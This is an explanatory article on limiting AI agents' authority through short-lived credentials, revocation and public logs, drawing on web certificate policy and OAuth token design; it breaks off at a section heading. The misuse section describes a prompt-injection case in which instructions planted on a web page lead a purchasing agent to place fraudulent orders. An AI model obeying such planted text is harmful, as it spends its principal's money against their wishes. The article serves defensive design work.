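# Short-lived credentials for AI agents as an alternative to logging and revocation

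## Three ways to limit what an agent is authorised to do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems on someone's behalf, such as booking travel, editing a code repository or ordering goods. To do this it presents a credential, a piece of signed or secret data that proves its identity or authority to the other system. The issuer can limit credentials in three main ways. It can let each one expire after a short time, revoke it (declare it invalid early) when something goes wrong, or record it in a public log where others can spot one that should not exist. Engineers developed all three methods long before AI agents existed, largely for the certificates that identify websites, and most of the evidence about them comes from that use.

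Suppose a firm authorises a purchasing agent for 30 days to place orders of up to $500 each. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, and its decision is the grant. The firm needs an issuer, a service that turns the grant into a credential the supplier can check. It may run the issuer itself or pay someone else to. The supplier's ordering system is the relying party, which receives the credential and decides whether to accept the order.

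A grant and a credential can last for different lengths of time. Under a 30-day grant, the issuer could give the agent one credential that lasts 30 days, or a new one-hour credential every hour, for a total of 720. Renewal means issuing the next credential before the current one expires. Cancelling a credential does not cancel the grant, so an issuer that still has the grant on file will keep renewing.

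*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says the supplier must be able to establish that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the agent has permission for the action. A later survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), separates recording who acts for whom from enforcing limits, which falls to the services the agent uses. The $500 ceiling therefore works only if the supplier's system reads it and rejects an order for $501. Under the proposal for agent logins in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), such a system would check that the credential exists and has not been revoked, that the signature is valid and answers a fresh challenge, and that the mandate (the signed statement of what the agent may do) has not expired and permits the action.

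AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a published specification for agent payments, covers nearly the same case as the purchasing agent. The user approves a set of constraints and signs a mandate that contains them and the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use the mandate. The agent later signs the specific purchase, and the merchant checks it against every constraint. This check uses ordinary deterministic code because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

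A limit of $500 per order does not cap total spending, because an agent can place a hundred $500 orders and spend $50,000 without exceeding it. To cap the total, someone has to keep a running count across suppliers. AP2 forbids an agent to present another mandate of this kind until it has received a rejection for the previous one. That would prevent several purchases under one approval, but it relies on the agent to follow the rule, and the specification treats the agent as untrusted.

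### Expiry

Expiry is the simplest control to describe. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson et al., 2008) sets out the standard format for certificates, in which the issuer writes a start date and an end date into the signed contents. The relying party checks the signature, compares the end date with its own clock, and rejects the certificate if the date has passed. Nobody can extend the date without invalidating the signature. Because the relying party can do all this alone, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and stored unsecured, and the check works even if the issuer and the principal are both offline.

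The expiry date is also fixed. The exposure window is the time during which a stolen or wrongly issued credential remains usable. If a thief copies a 30-day credential on the third day, the window is 27 days. With a one-hour credential, it is at most an hour, and half an hour on average if the theft happens at a random moment. These figures assume that the thief has not also taken whatever the agent uses to renew the credential.

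AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The purchasing agent's task is to buy things for 30 days, so its grant must still last 30 days, and only the credentials under it can be shorter. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, *Agent Authenticator* would require the second mandate to expire no later than the first and to permit only actions that the first permits, so the original end date would apply to the whole chain.

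### Revocation

Revocation can end a credential before it expires, but someone must first notice the problem, then the issuer must declare the credential invalid, and the relying party must learn of this before it accepts another order.

Software can sometimes detect a compromised credential automatically. In the *Agent Authenticator* design, each credential carries a counter that should rise with every use, and a counter that fails to rise suggests a copy and triggers revocation. More often, a person has to notice the problem. On the web, a certificate's holder can request revocation, and relying parties, software makers and other outsiders can file a problem report, which the certificate authority (the issuer of a web certificate) must investigate within 24 hours. These rules come from the CA/Browser Forum (2026), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common requirements.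 Except for certificates that count as short-lived, the authority must also revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised its private key, and within five days of obtaining evidence of misuse.

The relying party still has to learn that a certificate has been revoked. The older way to inform it is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed, time-stamped list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The relying party downloads a recent copy and checks that the certificate's serial number is not on it. Like certificates, the list can pass through untrusted servers, but it doesn't show a new revocation until the issuer publishes an update. Cooper and colleagues put the delay at up to an hour, a day or a week, depending on the publication schedule. Web certificate authorities must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation.

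The alternative is to check a single certificate at the moment of use. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) specifies how to do this. The relying party sends the certificate's identifier to a server called a responder and doesn't accept the certificate until it receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The protocol was designed with high-value funds transfers and large stock trades in mind, where a list from the previous day may be too out of date.

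An online answer can still be out of date, because the protocol (OCSP) allows responders to prepare answers in advance. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, an answer about a website's certificate stays valid for at least eight hours and at most ten days. At a minimum, "good" means only that no unexpired certificate with that serial number is revoked. That could be true of a certificate that the issuer never issued, although the web rules now bar most responders from answering "good" for an unassigned number. The relying party also depends on the responder. If it gets no reply, it can either refuse an order that may be legitimate or accept one that it has not checked.

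These delays add up. Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's 30-day credential on Monday morning and the firm notices on Tuesday morning. If the issuer takes its full 24 hours to revoke the credential and the supplier downloads the revocation list once a day, the thief may still be ordering on Thursday morning. The issuer's deadline covers only one of those three days. The other two depend on how closely the firm watches its accounts and how often the supplier downloads the list. The Forum says in its rules only that relying parties should check for revocation.

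### A public log

A principal cannot learn from expiry or revocation which credentials exist in its name. Website owners once had no way to find out which certificates had been issued for their sites. As Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs several certificate logs, explains, any public certificate authority can issue a certificate for any website, and browsers will trust it. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, forged a certificate for Google's domains and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google caught the forgery through certificate pinning, which specifies in advance the keys a site is expected to use, but pinning does not scale to the whole web. In 2013 a team at Google developed Certificate Transparency as a general remedy. By 2025 its logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates.

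A public log is an append-only record that anyone can read, built so that readers can detect whether an entry has been removed or altered. According to the Certificate Transparency project's website, the certificate authority first checks a request, then draws up a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a stated time. The authority puts these receipts into the final certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari require at least two.

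That demand makes the log nearly complete, because an issuer cannot stay in business if its certificates do not work in browsers. Google has since gone further. According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Chrome's programme for trusted authorities requires them to log every precertificate and final certificate from 15 June 2026.

The delay between a log issuing a receipt and adding the entry matters more for an agent than for a website. Logs of the original design usually have 24 hours to add an entry, so a credential that lasts one hour could expire most of a day before anyone saw it in the log. A newer design, the static log, returns the receipt only once the entry is in place, which takes seconds. Chrome requires these logs to include entries within a minute. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that the certificate authority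 Let's Encrypt would write only to static logs after November 2025 and shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026.

The log's entries form a Merkle tree. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and in practice any change to the data changes the fingerprint. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth is present, the log supplies three fingerprints: one for the third entry, one for the first two combined, and one for the last three combined. Anyone can combine these with the fourth entry's fingerprint and check whether the result matches the signed root. A similar proof shows that a later version of the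 log still contains everything in an earlier one.

Doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to a proof. In a single tree of 17 billion entries, a proof would need about 34 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte at 32 bytes each. But a monitor, which looks for unexpected entries, has to read every entry in the log. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, a blog post by the owner of the monitoring company SSLMate, puts the company's database, which holds the contents of every Certificate Transparency log, at 51 terabytes.

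Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, given some rule about what to admit. Web logs admit only certificates that lead back to a recognised issuer, because otherwise anyone could fill them with junk. An agent log might hold credentials or grants. The firm, or a monitor it pays, would look for entries that name the firm as principal and compare them with the authority the firm actually gave.

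The log can reveal a bad credential but does not prevent its use. Laurie and colleagues leave that to existing channels, such as asking the issuer to revoke the credential. They also concede that a dishonest log operator could show different readers different versions of the log. Their protocol does not solve this, so it has to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Theft, misissuance and misuse

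The purchasing agent's authority can fail through theft, misissuance or misuse, and the controls do not protect equally against all three. The CA/Browser Forum similarly lists a compromised key, an unauthorised request and misuse of a certificate as separate grounds for revocation. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, has a similar list in its title, although misissuance is broader than forgery because it includes an issuer's honest mistakes.

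In a theft, somebody else obtains the credential even though neither the issuer nor the agent did anything wrong. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI hacking framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of applications that use OAuth, a common protocol for delegated access. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organisations. Expiry addresses this failure by shortening the time a stolen copy is useful, and revocation addresses it once someone has noticed the theft. A public log of issued credentials does not help detect the theft, because the stolen credential is genuine and copying it adds no entry.

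Misissuance is the creation of a credential that should not exist. For example, an impostor might persuade the issuer that the firm has approved a second purchasing agent, a clerk might type $5,000 instead of $500, or an attacker might take over the issuer, as happened to DigiNotar. The firm cannot request revocation of a credential it doesn't know about. Public logs are meant to help it discover such credentials, which can then be revoked. Each one eventually expires anyway, but an issuer that is still deceived or controlled by the attacker will issue another.

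In misuse, the right agent holds a genuine credential but does something the firm did not want. Instructions planted on a web page might lead it to order 40 printers at $499 each from a fraudulent supplier. All 40 orders, totalling $19,960, pass the checks. Revocation is the control aimed at this, and it has to cover the grant as well as the current credential, or renewal will undo it. Expiry sets an outer limit at the end of the 30 days, but hourly credentials alone change little while the issuer keeps renewing them for an agent in good standing. A public log of credentials or grants shows only what the agent was allowed to do, which includes these orders. To notice them, the firm needs a record of the orders themselves, such as the signed receipts that merchants and payment processors return under AP2 for use in a dispute.

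## What web certificates show about replacing revocation with expiry

Browser makers and certificate authorities have argued for more than a decade about how far expiry can replace revocation on the web. Under their current rules, a certificate authority does not have to revoke a website certificate that lasts seven days or less. The requirement to revoke still applies to longer-lasting certificates, including the 47-day ones due to become the longest allowed in 2029.

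### Why revocation failed

An attacker who steals the private key for a shop's website can pose as the shop to any customer whose connection they can intercept, for example on a public wireless network. Revoking the site's certificate is supposed to prevent this by making the customer's browser refuse to connect.

Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) reported in *Stale TLS Certificates* that Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge did not check the revocation status of ordinary website certificates. By default, curl (a common tool for fetching data from the web) and many programming libraries did not check it either. Agents often reach other services through such software, so they may also miss revocations. Mozilla Firefox and Apple Safari did check, but they usually went ahead if no answer arrived, a policy called soft-fail. An attacker who can intercept the connection can also block the browser's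 request for the revocation status, which defeats the check in the situation it was designed for.

Browsers could remedy this by refusing the connection whenever the answer is missing, but then a fault at one authority's status server, or an attack on it, would cut visitors off from every site that uses that authority. Browser makers have mostly declined to take that risk. Firefox made an exception for certificates marked OCSP Must-Staple, which commits the site to delivering a recent status answer itself.

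Checking for revocation also reduces the visitor's privacy and takes time. A browser that asks an authority about a certificate reveals which site its user is opening. One page may load content from many domains, and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the CA/Browser Forum proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes, notes that the browser may then have to wait for dozens of answers or give up on them.

The CA/Browser Forum acknowledged in the same ballot that certificate authorities do not revoke every problematic certificate. Some miss the deadline even after identifying every certificate they must revoke.

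Newer designs avoid some of these problems. Ma and colleagues suggested that revocation could become effective if browsers adopted and strictly enforced CRLite, which gives the browser a compressed record of revoked certificates to check locally. Mozilla turned on CRLite in Firefox in 2025, so the account above, which describes the web of 2023, now understates how well Firefox handles revocation.

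### The argument for letting certificates expire

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that the relying party should decide how recent its evidence must be, since it bears the risk of a wrong decision. The simplest recent evidence is a recently issued certificate. A site could fetch a new certificate and present it, so the relying party would not need a revocation list. Rivest still wanted a separate mechanism for stolen keys.

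*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) proposed applying the idea to the web. Authorities would issue certificates valid for a few days, and servers would fetch replacements automatically. Browsers would need no new revocation mechanism, because they already reject expired certificates.

Expiry is safer than revocation against attackers, but a failed renewal can take a working site offline. If a browser doesn't learn that a certificate has been revoked, it accepts the bad certificate, and perhaps nobody notices. A missed renewal makes the browser reject a good certificate, and the site's owner finds out through complaints from visitors.

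Expiry also depends on the relying party's clock. Ristić (2026) warned in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available* that visitors whose clocks are wrong may reject very short-lived certificates, though he had seen no complaints about this for a couple of years.

### From 398 days to 47

The Forum's first rules allowed a certificate to last 60 months. By 2018 the limit was 825 days. Helme (2026), in *The First Reduction in Their History*, recalls that a ballot for a further cut failed in 2019 and that Apple then imposed a one-year cap in 2020. The exact limit, 398 days, covers a 366-day leap year, a 31-day month for renewal, and one spare day.

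Apple also proposed the next cut, ballot SC-081v3, with the support of Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo. The Forum adopted it in April 2025. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favour.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check |
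|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Before it issues a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a random value to appear on the site. It may then reuse the result for later certificates, for the period shown in the last column. Under the old limits, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a 398-day-old check, so a browser might rely on a fact that nobody had confirmed for 796 days. From March 2029, the longest such gap will be 57 days. If the reuse period had stayed at 398 days, the gap would have been 445 days, and most of the benefit of the shorter certificates would have been lost.

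The Forum's main argument was that the facts an authority confirms when it issues a certificate become less likely to be true over time. The domain may change owners, or someone else may obtain the key. A shorter lifetime limits how long an outdated certificate stays valid, even if nobody reports the change.

The Forum also argued that relying parties enforce expiry far more dependably than revocation. In its words, "Certificate validity periods, and their enforcement by relying parties, are incredibly reliable." In the ballot, the Forum called revocation complementary and did not propose to abolish it. With shorter lifetimes, authorities would need to revoke a smaller share of certificates, and a revoked certificate that browsers still accepted would expire sooner.

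Short certificate lifetimes also help when researchers find a weakness in a cryptographic method, because sites have to replace every certificate that uses it and long lifetimes slow this down. Ma and colleagues note that the web took three years to phase out certificates based on SHA-1, an outdated hash function.

### How often certificates go stale

The Forum cited the study by Ma and colleagues as evidence of the danger. They had presented it to members in October 2024, six months before the vote, and described a certificate as a "cached attestation". A cache stores an answer to avoid asking again, and that answer can go out of date.

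The study covers three situations in which an outsider holds a working key for a domain they do not control. In the first, the key is stolen or exposed. In the second, the domain changes owners and the previous owner still has the old certificate and its key. Ma and colleagues point out that somebody could buy a domain, obtain a 13-month certificate for it, return the domain for a full refund and wait for the next buyer. In the third, a site's owner leaves a hosting or content delivery company that managed the certificate, and the company keeps the key until the certificate expires.

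To count these cases, the researchers collected five billion certificates from public logs, covering 2013 to May 2023, and compared them with other records:

- For stolen keys, they downloaded the authorities' revocation lists every day for about six months and picked out the revocations that gave key compromise as the reason.
- For changes of owner, they looked for .com and .net domains with a new creation date in the middle of a certificate's life. Such a domain must have lapsed before somebody registered it again.
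- For departures from a hosting company, they scanned internet address records daily for three months and counted the domains that stopped pointing to Cloudflare.

They then estimated the effect of shorter lifetime limits. They took each stale certificate that exceeded a trial limit, moved its expiry date earlier to meet the limit, and added up the days an outsider would still have held a working key.

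If an owner obtains a 398-day certificate and gives up the domain on day 50, the former owner has a working key for another 348 days. A 90-day limit reduces this to 40 days, and a 45-day limit reduces it to zero because the certificate has already expired.

| Cause | New stale certificates per day | Median stale period | Fewer stale days with a 215-day limit | With a 90-day limit | With a 45-day limit |
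|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or exposed key | 493 | 398 days | 44.3% | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| Change of domain owner | 2,593 | 90 days | 35.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Departure from Cloudflare | 9,495 | 300 days | 45.3% | 75.3% | 97.7% |

These reductions are probably overestimates because the method assumes that nobody renews the shortened certificates. In the example, renewal software might have fetched a new 45-day certificate on day 30, leaving the former owner with a working key until day 75. Ma and colleagues call automation a double-edged sword because it makes short lifetimes practical but can also keep renewing a certificate for a domain that the owner is about to give up. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives a 29–67% reduction in stale days for a 90-day limit, while its detailed results give 75–87%.

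Shorter lifetimes prevent more stale certificates from some causes than from others. With a 90-day limit, up to 56% of the certificates that became stale through a change of owner would have expired before the change. For stolen keys the figure is only 1%, because nearly all the reported thefts came within 90 days of issue, though a shorter limit would still have reduced the time thieves had to use the keys. The 1% may not be typical, because more than 65% of the key-compromise revocations followed a single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy in late 2021.

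The researchers acknowledge that their counts are too low, because they cover only one content delivery company and two domain endings and miss domains that pass directly from one owner to another. The researchers also had no data on whether anyone had used a stale certificate in an attack, so the amount of harm is unknown. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owner, about 1% had a record of malware or malicious pages from a time when the previous owner could have held the key. The study therefore shows that opportunities for attack are common and that shorter certificate lifetimes would reduce them, but it doesn't show how many attacks would be prevented.

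Public logs would not have exposed these certificates, since each was legitimate when the authority issued it.

### The certificates that need no revocation

Two years before it agreed on the 47-day limit, the CA/Browser Forum allowed expiry to replace revocation for short-lived certificates. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) passed by 28 certificate authorities to one, with Google, Mozilla and Apple also in favour. It made the online status service, OCSP, optional and required authorities to publish revocation lists. It first defined short-lived certificates as those that last ten days or less. The limit is seven days for those issued since 15 March 2026.

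The Forum chose ten days to match the longest time a status answer may stay valid. A browser could receive the answer "good" just before the authority revoked a certificate, and rely on that answer for the next ten days. A ten-day certificate that nobody can revoke leaves the browser no worse off. This suggests that, in general, expiry can replace revocation if a credential's lifetime is no longer than the time that news of a revocation might take to arrive.

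The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* do not require a certificate authority to revoke a short-lived certificate, even if its key is stolen or the certificate is misused. The authority may still revoke it. It may also leave out the address where a browser would look up the certificate's status.

The rules on complaints make no such exception. The authority must still accept problem reports around the clock and investigate each one within the usual 24 hours, even if the certificate will expire by the end of the week.

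The exemption also doesn't cover the authority's own certificates. An authority normally signs website certificates with a key that has its own certificate, which can last for years. If an attacker steals this key, the authority above it in the chain must revoke the key's certificate within seven days. Short lifetimes for website certificates don't help here, because the attacker can sign new ones.

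A 47-day certificate lasts far too long to qualify for the exemption. If a thief steals its key on the day of issue and revocation fails, the thief can use it for 47 days, compared with seven for the longest short-lived certificate. If the theft happens at a random point in the certificate's life, the averages are 23.5 days and 3.5 days. The 2025 ballot therefore limits the damage from a failed revocation but does not remove the duty to revoke.

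### Let's Encrypt's move to shorter certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has issued free 90-day certificates since it began in 2015. In January 2026 it made 160-hour certificates available to all its users. These last six days and 16 hours, just within the seven-day limit for exemption from revocation. The announcement, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives the unreliability of revocation as a reason. With a 90-day certificate, many relying parties could remain exposed to a stolen key for up to 90 days.

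Users have to opt in to the 160-hour certificates, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. It does require them for IP addresses, because these change hands more readily than domain names. Well beyond the web, it makes sense to give a credential a shorter life when the fact it asserts can change faster.

The default is changing more slowly. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) set out the timetable. Users could opt for 45-day certificates from 13 May 2026. The default falls to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, more than a year before the Forum's deadline. On the same two dates, the period for reusing a domain check falls from 30 days to ten days and then to seven hours. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) confirmed the first change and added that the last 90-day certificate should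 expire on 11 May 2027.

Let's Encrypt also shut down its OCSP service, one of the two ways to announce a revocation, on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect visitors' privacy. It now relies on revocation lists.

The vast majority of the certificates that Let's Encrypt issues still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026. The web has therefore not yet tested expiry without revocation on a large scale. The sites that volunteer for six-day certificates are also likely to have the best automation, so their success will not prove that every site could manage with them.

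### Objections to 47 days

*Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) opened the vote on the Forum's mailing list, where four of the five abstaining authorities gave their reasons. Three of the four accepted the value of shorter lifetimes but had doubts about the size or pace of this cut.

TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, said that cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 100 days to 47 was too drastic and that nobody could show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carries. SECOM, a Japanese certificate authority, agreed with the long-term direction but could not explain to its customers why the limit should be 47 days instead of 90.

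The study by Ma and colleagues offers a partial reply, because it tested limits of 90 and 45 days. It estimates that moving from 90 days to 45 would remove about 58% of the remaining stale days for stolen keys, 75% for changes of owner and 91% for departures from Cloudflare. These are large reductions, but stale days don't measure attacks, so TWCA's complaint that nobody has measured the risk itself still stands.

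TWCA also feared that some sites would give up encryption. An expired certificate triggers a full-window browser warning, while unencrypted HTTP gets only a small warning beside the address. An owner who cannot automate renewal might therefore prefer having no certificate to having one that keeps expiring. Visitors would then lose the protection that even an expired certificate gives them.

Supporters of the change answer that the ballot spreads the cuts over three years so that the Forum can change course if problems appear. HARICA, a Greek authority, voted in favour because it expected members to adjust the dates if they saw concrete evidence. The ballot's sponsors also pointed out that an authority may have to revoke a certificate within 24 hours, so every site should already be able to replace one within a day. They admitted that many sites cannot, which somewhat weakens their argument.

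Let's Encrypt chose 90-day certificates in 2015 partly because owners could still renew by hand at that interval, and it now judges that automation is common enough for shorter lifetimes. This makes a mass retreat from encryption unlikely, but it isn't enough to estimate how many sites would fail to keep up. The first real evidence should come after March 2027, when owners who renew by hand will have to do so at least every 100 days.

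Japan Registry Services was unsure whether the timetable was achievable. IdenTrust, an American authority, supported the changes for certificates that verify only a domain, but saw no security benefit in shorter lifetimes for certificates that also identify the organisation behind it. However, a thief can use a stolen key equally well with either kind of certificate. An organisation's legal identity does change slowly, and the ballot allows for this by letting authorities reuse identity checks for 398 days.

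### What carries over to agents

Agents' credentials will go stale in much the same way. Suppose the firm with the purchasing agent moves to a different agent provider. The old provider may still hold a working credential, just as Cloudflare kept the keys of customers who had left. A short lifetime ends the old provider's access even if the firm forgets about the credential, but only if the issuer checks the grant again before each renewal. Renewing on the basis of an old check can extend authority that is out of date, which is why the Forum cut the reuse period for checks along with the certificate lifetime.

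The test implied by the ten-day rule also applies to agents, with different numbers. In the earlier theft example, the issuer and the supplier each add a day's delay, so a revocation can take two days to take effect. A credential that lasts two days or less is then at least as good as revocation, provided that the issuer stops renewing it. But if the supplier checks every order with the issuer, revocation works within seconds, and even a one-hour credential is a poor substitute.

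AI agents may not face all the problems browsers have had with revocation, so designers should not rule it out because of the web's experience. A certificate authority doesn't know which browsers will rely on a certificate, and those browsers need its status before they can show a page. A firm's purchasing agent, by contrast, might deal with 20 suppliers. The issuer of its credentials could notify all of them directly, and an order can usually wait a second or two for a status check. If the firm runs the issuer, it loses little privacy by letting the issuer see which suppliers the agent uses.

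The largest difference is that a web certificate only identifies a server, by tying a domain name to a key, and sets no limits on what the server may do. The purchasing agent's credential also has to convey that the agent may spend up to $500 an order. A web certificate becomes inaccurate when circumstances change, such as when the domain gets a new owner. The agent can misuse a credential that is still fully accurate, as with the fraudulent printer orders, and the study of stale certificates does not measure this kind of failure. An authority can also check control of a domain automatically in seconds, whereas the firm must decide whether an agent should keep its spending power.

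Web certificate lifetimes are also a poor guide to how long an agent's credential can safely last. To exploit a stale web certificate, an attacker has to get between a visitor and the site. Someone who steals the purchasing agent's credential, along with any key it requires, can start ordering at once from anywhere. At one $500 order a minute, an hour of access would cost the firm $30,000. Seven days of access, the longest lifetime that web rules allow without requiring revocation, would cost just over $5 million.

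## Issuing expiring credentials to an agent

Two existing systems can give an agent credentials that last an hour or less. OAuth, the protocol behind many "connect your account" buttons, issues access tokens that specify what the agent may do. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program an expiring identity document, which the platform replaces automatically. A firm may well need both, because an OAuth issuer has to identify the program requesting a token, and SPIFFE can establish that identity without a stored password.

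*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how to combine the two. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues work for identity, security and cloud companies and for OpenAI.

### How the agent gets an access token

OAuth calls the issuer an authorization server. Assume for now that the firm runs one and that the supplier trusts it. The purchasing agent would then get its token and use it as follows:

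1. The agent works out what access it needs and sends a manager's browser to the authorization server with the request.
2. The manager signs in there, preferably with a passkey (a login method that resists phishing), and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the server, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
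5. The agent attaches the token to each order it sends to the supplier.

The agent never receives the manager's password. The code passes through the manager's browser, where someone might copy it, but a copy is useless to anyone who cannot also prove in step 4 that they are the agent. Kasselman and colleagues rule out a fixed, long-lived secret for this proof. Anyone who stole it could pose as the agent for months, even if the access tokens expired quickly.

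The first step is to turn an instruction such as "keep the office supplied with paper" into a list of permissions. This is harder than it looks, and Kasselman and colleagues leave it out of their draft. If the agent writes the list, the manager's approval may be the only check on it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A single approval for 30 days avoids that, but the limits will stay tight only if the manager reads that request carefully.

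Some purchases, such as a $2,000 printer, will still need a fresh decision. The authorization server can send a notification to the manager's phone and issue a token for the purchase if the manager accepts. The draft requires the authorization server to issue a grant that others can verify. An "approve" button in the agent's own window is therefore not enough, because the supplier cannot check what somebody clicked there.

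### What the supplier checks

An access token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields with the issuer's signature attached. A one-hour token for the purchasing agent might contain these fields:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | auth.firm.example | The issuer |
| `sub` | firm-purchasing | The principal |
| `client_id` | purchasing-agent | The agent |
| `aud` | orders.supplier.example | The audience: the service that may accept the token |
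| `scope` | orders:create | The general permission |
| `authorization_details` | Up to $500 per order | Specific limits |
| `iat` | 7 December 2026, 09:00 | Time of issue |
| `exp` | 7 December 2026, 10:00 | Time of expiry |
| `jti` | 8c41f0 | A unique number for this token |

When an order arrives, the supplier first checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it can download in advance. It then checks that the token's audience is its own ordering system, so that another supplier can't take a token it received from the agent and use it there. The supplier also checks that the scope covers the request. This token lets the agent create an order but not change the firm's delivery address. At 10:01 the supplier rejects the token because it has expired.

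The supplier can do all this alone, as with a certificate. Some authorization servers instead issue tokens that the supplier can't interpret, so it has to ask the server about each one.

The $500 limit needs its own field because a scope is only a label with no place for an amount. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds such a field, `authorization_details`. Alternatively, the relying party can keep the limits in its own policy. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a Coalition for Secure AI paper with contributors from companies including Google, Amazon and IBM, gives an example of such a policy for an agent that processes invoices. The agent may pay only if it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the recipient is an approved supplier and the risk score is below 70.

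That works well when the firm runs the payment system itself. With 20 outside suppliers, each would have to enter the firm's limits and keep them up to date. If the limits are in the token, the firm can change them in one place, and the change reaches every supplier with the next token. The suppliers have to agree on how to write an order limit, because the extension standardises the field but leaves most of its contents to the services that use it.

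Issuers also differ in where they put the agent's identity. Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`, as in the sample, while the Coalition for Secure AI puts it in `act`. Both put the principal in `sub`, so a supplier that reads only `sub` would treat the agent's orders as if a person at the firm had placed them.

### Narrower tokens for single tasks

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare prices. If the purchasing agent passes on its own access token, the second agent can place orders too. Token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a weaker token. The purchasing agent sends its current token to the authorization server and asks for one with a particular audience and scope, such as permission to read one supplier's price list. It can also send a token that identifies the second agent. The server checks the request against its own rules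 and returns a new token.

The new token can use impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it contains only the firm's identity, so the supplier cannot tell from the token that an agent is involved. With delegation, `sub` still identifies the firm, and `act` identifies the agent now acting for it. An `act` can contain another `act` to record earlier agents in the chain, but under RFC 8693 these nested entries are informational only and don't affect the supplier's decision.

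The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple tool-like operations. It recommends that permissions narrow at each hand-over and that firms limit the length of the delegation chain, and it forbids giving any agent more authority than the principal has. Token exchange does not guarantee these limits by itself, because the authorization server's rules determine what it issues. If those rules are careless, the server could return a token as powerful as the one it received.

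In the coalition's invoice example, an accounts-payable employee signs in and the agent receives a token that identifies them both. The token lets the agent view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. The agent can exchange this token for a separate one for each system it uses. If a thief steals the token for the document store, the payment system will not accept it.

The steps so far rely on the supplier trusting the firm's authorization server, but many suppliers will trust only their own. For those suppliers, Kasselman and colleagues recommend two exchanges. The agent first gives its current token to the firm's server and receives a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server. It then gives that statement to the supplier's server and receives an access token for the supplier's ordering system.

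This reduces the firm's control over expiry. The firm can make its signed statement valid for five minutes, but the supplier's server sets how long the resulting access token lasts. To get one-hour tokens everywhere, the firm would have to agree on that limit with each of the 20 suppliers.

A firm may also rent its agent from a platform that runs agents for many customers. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft by an engineer at Anthropic, proposes that the platform sign a statement for each agent, using a separate issuer for each customer. A supplier would configure its server once to trust the firm's issuer, and the firm's new agents could then get tokens by presenting their signed statements.

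Tokens can also leak inside the supplier's systems, where one order may pass through separate programs for stock, payment and delivery. If each program forwards the agent's access token, an attacker might find it in a log or crash report and use it to place a larger order. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the supplier exchange the access token on arrival for a transaction token, which is tied to the details of that one order. An attacker who copied the transaction token for a $40 order could not use it to place a $500 one.

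### How SPIFFE establishes which program is asking

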